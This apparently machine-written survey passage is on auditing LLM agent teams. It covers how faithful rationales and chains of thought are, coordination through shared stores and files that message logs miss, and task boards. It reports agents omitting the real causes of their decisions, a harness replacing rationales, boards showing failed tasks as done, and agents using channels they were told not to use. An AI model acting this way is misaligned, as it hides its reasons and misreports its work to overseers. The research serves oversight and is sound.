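Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced a decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. They require that the conclusion depend on the stated steps and that the account include every important cause. They also ask for the reasoning to be sound, although an account can faithfully describe mistaken reasoning.

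Experimenters test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by changing something in the prompt and comparing the effect on the answer with the model's explanation. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who inserted a suggested answer into questions. Models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, and other researchers have argued that such tests can exaggerate how often explanations leave out the real reasons.

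A more recent experiment used a format close to a rationale field. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, such as an emergency triage assistant. Each model had to write "INSPECT" or "SKIP" and then give its reasoning in three to five sentences. Tafveez took cases where a model had skipped the inspection, changed one feature of the scenario and asked again.

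| Change to the scenario | Decisions that switched to inspecting | New explanations that mentioned the changed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection became free | 91% to 100% | 97% to 100% |
| The evidence became a named report instead of general records | 48% to 80% | 20% to 68% |
| The stated chance of a problem rose to 70% (Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92% to 97% |

The cost of inspection had a strong effect, and the models nearly always mentioned it. The middle row is the most troubling for an auditor, because how the evidence was presented often changed the decision without appearing in the explanation. The last row is easier to defend, since an agent can consider a probability and still find it too low to change its decision.

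These percentages don't show how often explanations fail in general. Tafveez chose cases where each change was likely to matter, and each test had only 25 to 45 cases per model. The models may also find it easier to name a changed number than a changed style of presentation.

### Reasons given in agent teams

Messages between agents can also contain after-the-fact reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question separately, read each other's replies and answer again. When an agent changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point after it had read the replies but before it had written any reasoning, and made it answer immediately. They did the same with agents that reconsidered their answers without seeing replies.

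| Model | Changes already settled after reading other agents | Changes already settled when reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the changes, the agent gave its new answer before writing the argument that supposedly led to it. The argument could still be the real reason for the change, because the agent may have been repeating one that had just persuaded it. In the Qwen team, the reasoning in other agents' messages had more influence than their bare answers.

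Agents gave the same text more weight when the prompt labelled it as their own earlier reply, though the label had nothing to do with the argument. An auditor who saw only the exchange of arguments could miss this. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

The harness can also make a recorded reason misleading. In a simulation described in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a program sampled each agent's action separately from the rationale the agent had written. If the two disagreed, the program discarded the rationale and sometimes had the model write another to fit the action. When agents could see each other's rationales, 11% of decisions had a replacement rationale. The researchers disclosed this, but if another harness did the same without logging it, an auditor would find a consistent record.

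### A short rationale field or longer messages

None of these studies compared a short rationale field with the longer messages it would replace, but their results suggest strengths and weaknesses of both.

The main advantage of a field is that a program can read it reliably. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and compared the decision each one stated with the move it made. A program that searched the agents' free text for the decision found a mismatch in 26.4% of the cases it could read for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the agents had to write their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the program mistaking moves the agents had only considered for their decisions.

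Labelled fields also exposed contradictions in the agents' reasoning. In another test, agents stated their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, their rule for choosing a move and their decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%. By the rule it had just written, it should have raised the bet, but it only matched the previous one because the hand seemed "marginal". Haiku made this kind of error in about 11% of its decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in about 3%. A program can find such contradictions much more easily in labelled fields than in an ordinary conversation.

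A consistent entry can still omit the real cause. The labelled lines showed whether Haiku's decision followed from its stated numbers, but not what had led it to those numbers. A short field also has less room than a message log to record doubt.

The order of the fields also matters, because a model writes in sequence and a rationale written after the decision can't have influenced it. A rationale written first can influence the decision but may not, as the early answers in Batra and colleagues' experiment show.

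Requiring a rationale can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that asking for a one-sentence explanation made most conversational models' choices about risk more rational, but asking for a long mathematical explanation often led to less rational choices than asking for the short one. A team that has to fill in a rationale field may therefore behave differently from one that doesn't.

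Some evidence favors keeping longer text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that monitors generally learn more from longer chains of thought. But the messages that agents send each other aren't chains of thought, and a log may not include the chains. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. An organization that replaces messages with short rationales may therefore lose less of the original reasoning than it expects, because much of it was never in the log.

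Other results are more favorable to stated reasons in either format. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations help others predict its behavior on similar questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input to change their own prediction. The edits worked about 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Explanations from today's largest models may therefore be better than the results for small models suggest, although Tafveez found important omissions in frontier models too.

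An auditor can treat a rationale in either format as a hypothesis and test it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were causing the error by renaming them "a" and "b". The error then occurred once in 30 attempts. A full investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

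Even then, Karvonen and colleagues caution that many of the explanations are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause, and they rely instead on the measured effect of each edit. If the recycling team's researcher released the figures just as often in reruns without the checker's confirmation, the confirmation would not be its real reason for releasing them, even though the facts in its rationale were true.

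## Coordination that takes place outside the messages or the record

An auditor can test the reason for a decision only if some record shows the decision. Agents also influence each other through shared storage, files and the work itself, and message logs and coordination records may both omit this influence.

### A store that the agents didn't know they shared

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines a case with no messages. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a small store where they could list, read and save entries. Each agent's prompt presented the store as part of its own workspace and did not mention other agents or sharing, but all four agents used the same store.

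Two of the four agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, agent 0 had to add the digits of 861298, agent 2 had to add the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number, so each needed a value the other had saved. The remaining two agents had tasks they could finish alone.

| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store, which is empty | Lists the store, which is empty |
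| 1 | Saves `C_B` = 34 | Saves `C_A` = 39 |
| 2 | Lists the store and sees `C_A` | Lists the store and sees `C_B` |
| 3 | Reads `C_A` and gets 39 | Reads `C_B` and gets 34 |
| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

A message log of this run would be empty, while a log of the store would show the whole exchange. An execution trace would show that agent 0 read the value 39, but the store didn't show agents who had written an entry. An auditor would have to search the other agents' traces to find where the 39 came from.

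The researchers then added a private condition, in which the prompts stayed the same but each agent could see only its own entries. In another condition, they removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". A second researcher in the same group ran every condition on a separately built version of the environment. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, with 50 runs per condition in each version.

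| Condition | Runs where an agent read another's entry (original / rebuilt) | Runs where both halves of the pair answered correctly (original / rebuilt) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared store, no instruction to check again | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private store | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Every agent in the pair looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. Without an ordinary sentence in the prompt about checking their work, none of them listed it again after their partner had saved something. Coordination therefore depended on that sentence, and an auditor would need the agents' prompts to understand why only some teams coordinated.

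In the original version's main experiment, GPT-5.4 agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 2 of 50, and two of the three Gemini models never did. The models with low rates mostly saved nothing for a partner to find. When the researchers put the partner's value in the store beforehand, all four models tested used it almost every time, including Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model that had never coordinated. So a company whose agents have ignored a shared store so far can't assume they will keep ignoring it.

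The second researcher rebuilt the environment from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results. Most of the main experiment's pattern recurred, but GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 7 of 28 valid runs instead of 26 of 49. GPT-5.4 couldn't be compared, because the software couldn't parse replies in 49 of its 50 rebuilt runs. With the second researcher's own wording of the tasks, both agents in GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. The original wording also named the two values, which gave the agents a shared vocabulary that real teams may lack.

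None of this shows that the agents meant to cooperate. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their results just as often when the store was private, as if they were keeping notes for themselves. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry, and only 21 mentioned another worker, process or person. An auditor could tell from the store's log that agent 0 used agent 2's figure, but not whether agent 2 intended to send it.

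Reading an entry doesn't prove influence either. In the run above, the other two agents both saved a result under the name `eighth_term`. One saved 52, later read the other's 77, judged it incorrect and submitted 52. In one set of 50 rebuilt runs, GPT-5 nano appeared to coordinate in 17, but in 15 of those the agents had only gone back to entries they had written themselves, which another agent had since replaced. To separate these cases, an auditor needs to know who wrote each value, which values it replaced and who read it.

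### How teams divide their coordination between messages and files

In an ordinary team, the agents know about each other and can choose how to communicate. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded the messages, file writes and file reads in 1,902 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly in teams of two to eight agents. In one task, each agent held part of the specification for a single program. In the other, the agents handled consecutive steps of a processing chain.

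On the shared specification, the average number of messages rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. Much of the growth came from agents contacting each teammate for the first time. But on a longer, sixteen-step chain, teams of eight sent 47.0 messages and teams of sixteen sent 46.8, because the larger teams increasingly wrote to everyone at once. When a message goes to everyone, an auditor can tell who could have known its contents, but not as easily who was supposed to act on them.

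The number of teammates an agent kept in contact with also depended on the task. With eight agents, the average was 5.5 of 7 teammates on the shared specification and 3.0 on the chain. With sixteen agents on the sixteen-step chain, it was 0.28 of 15. Those agents passed their work through files, so an auditor who looked only at direct messages could wrongly conclude that they had worked alone.

Message volume is also an unreliable guide to coordination because it can vary widely between repeated runs. The researchers ran the same configurations twice with the same model and prompts, and in one case the average fell from 31.4 messages per run to 2.0.

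Some teams had to pass all shared information through files. On the shared specification, this reduced output tokens by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight, compared with teams that could choose how to share information. An agent has to repeat a message for each recipient but only has to write a file once. On the chain, where the agents already relied on files, the same rule increased output tokens by 17% with four agents and 10% with eight.

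Developers whose agents send many messages therefore have a financial reason to move coordination into files, and as they do, an auditor who reads only messages will see less of it. In a later set of eight-agent runs, the rule cut the average from 134 messages to 26. Agents can also learn from files not meant for them. In 129 of the main runs, an agent opened a teammate's private instructions and could have learned the teammate's part of the task without asking.

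A full message log can still lack the decision an auditor is looking for. On an eight-step invoice calculation, all ten teams of eight agents failed because two neighboring agents, each given half of the rounding rule, handled rounding differently. All ten teams discussed rounding, but none agreed on how to do it. Smaller teams, in which one agent handled both steps, succeeded in nine of ten runs at each size. A coordination record might have shown that this agreement was missing, but only if someone had thought to require an entry for each agreement between neighboring steps.

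In one group of teams with an active lead, described in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), 84% of messages went from workers to the lead, and workers sent each other less than one message per task. Most messages were status reports, so the log consisted largely of the agents' own accounts of their progress.

### What a task board leaves out

A board records status reports as fields, but agents that have one still send messages. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) gave teams a shared graph of tasks, dependencies, owners and statuses, which they present partly as a way to audit the teams. These teams sent fewer messages than the other kinds of team compared, but the lead still received messages from the agents in addition to seeing the graph. An auditor who had only the graph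 would miss those messages. The lead can also close a task that its worker hasn't finished, so the auditor needs the history of changes as well as the final status.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a run in which three agents each announced by message that they had claimed the same task. A shared list can prevent this, but only if agents use it correctly. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an early design at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which agents claimed tasks and updated their status in a shared file. A lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time, but some agents failed to release the lock and others changed the file without taking it. Cursor later replaced this design with separate planners and workers.

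No published study seems to have measured how completely a team keeps its shared board up to date. The closest evidence comes from single agents. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models work through simulated customer-service tasks and end each reply with a label for the stage they had reached. A program worked out the correct label from the state of the simulation. The results below are for telecom tasks.

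| Models | Correct midway through the task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 5.8% to 11.5% | 87.3% to 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 74% to 100% | 48% to 64% |

The older models mostly named a stage they had already passed. The newer ones usually named the current stage during the work but often failed to report that it was finished. Some of those errors may reflect a different idea of "completed", for example when the agent had handed the customer to a person. GPT-6 Astra's figures also depend on removing the wrapper it put around its replies, because the strict version of the program couldn't read any of its labels. Four other models left out the label nearly every time they should have given one. If agents behave the same way on a shared board, the board's statuses will often be wrong or missing even when the work goes well.

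*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) includes examples of the opposite error, a failed task marked as done. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill describe their company's board, which has exact fields for topic, status and assigned agents, and a free-text field for everything else. In their case study, one agent delegated 16 real tasks to another. Three ended in errors, and the board showed all three as "done". This contradicts their argument that "the medium is the audit log", with no gap between what happened and what was logged.

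In one of them, a worker had to compile a document and report on the result, but it stopped with an error and never wrote the report. The system still marked the task as done, because it does this for any delegated task when the worker stops, whatever the reason. To find the failure, an auditor would have had to look outside the board, at the exit status or a reply file in the worker's output folder. The sample is small and comes from one deployment, but the same mistake would recur because a rule in the software caused it.

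The argument that agents will notice gaps in a record they depend on applies much better to missing updates than to false ones. If a finished task still appears as "in progress", which Anthropic warns can happen in Claude Code, the tasks that depend on it can't start, and someone will probably investigate. If a failed task is marked "done", the work can continue, so the team is less likely to notice the error.

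An entry can also suggest a review that never happened. In Claude Code, a teammate working in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval. According to Anthropic, the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. An auditor who didn't know this could mistake the approval for evidence that the lead had reviewed the plan.

One remedy is to record an agent's judgment separately from what the software observed. In *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the coordinating agent decides whether a question on the task board is resolved, while the software records whether each job ran, failed, timed out or was canceled. With both records, an auditor could see that the coordinator had marked a question as resolved even though the worker assigned to it had crashed.

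The free-text field on the Agent Board creates a different gap because the software never interprets what agents write there about what they are waiting for and what they plan to do next. An auditor has to read it much like a message. When an agent updates a task, it replaces the whole entry, so if two agents post at once, one update is lost and the board doesn't detect it. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the agents' instructions to prevent it.

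### Closing channels or logging them

An organization can deal with these gaps by closing the other channels or logging them. Closing a channel lets an auditor rule out its use without searching a log. With a private store, for example, agent 0 couldn't have read agent 2's number.

Telling agents not to use a channel may not stop them from using it. When Destefanis and Aste told agents not to write coordination files, every recorded write in 270 team runs on the shared specification went to the program they had to deliver. But when they told agents to pass all information through files, about three quarters of the runs on that task still contained messages. The researchers counted messages without analyzing their content, so some may only have announced that a file was ready. An auditor can rely on a channel being closed only if software enforces the restriction, as PatchBoard's kernel does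 for its shared document.

Closing a channel can also prevent useful work. With the private store, no pair found the answer, because the agents had no other way to exchange results. A normal team could send messages instead, but it would lose any exchange its developers hadn't planned for. Some channels are also part of the task, since teams that couldn't write coordination files still revised the program they were building, and any agent could learn from what a teammate had put in it.

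Logging doesn't restrict how agents work, but a gap in the log looks the same as inactivity. Destefanis and Aste recorded files that agents opened or changed with the harness's file tools, but not those they handled with shell commands. In ten runs the log contained no write of the finished program, although the program existed. Nothing in the log showed that these writes were missing, and the same was true of the model replies missing from SWE-agent's records.

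An outside ledger of model traffic and file changes would catch most of this, but it could still miss a script that uses a teammate's file without showing the contents to the model. Covering that case requires logging file reads too.

More logging also gives auditors more to read. In one run in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, 45% of replies achieved nothing, and several only congratulated a teammate. A program can narrow down what they need to read by listing each time one agent read something another had written. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) makes such a list easier to build by storing every message as a file with a sender, recipients and a status, so that messages and files share one history.

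Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate storage for agents that don't need to share. Agents that do need to share should have clearly named shared areas with a log of who wrote what. This seems the most practical option, because it reduces the number of places an auditor has to check without blocking exchanges the team needs.

For the recycling team, it could mean a private scratch space for each agent and one shared folder for sources and drafts. To find out whether the writer ever saw the 43%, an auditor could then check the writer's messages and the log of what it read in the folder. The auditor would also have to check the writer's web searches, since it could have found the council's final report on its own.
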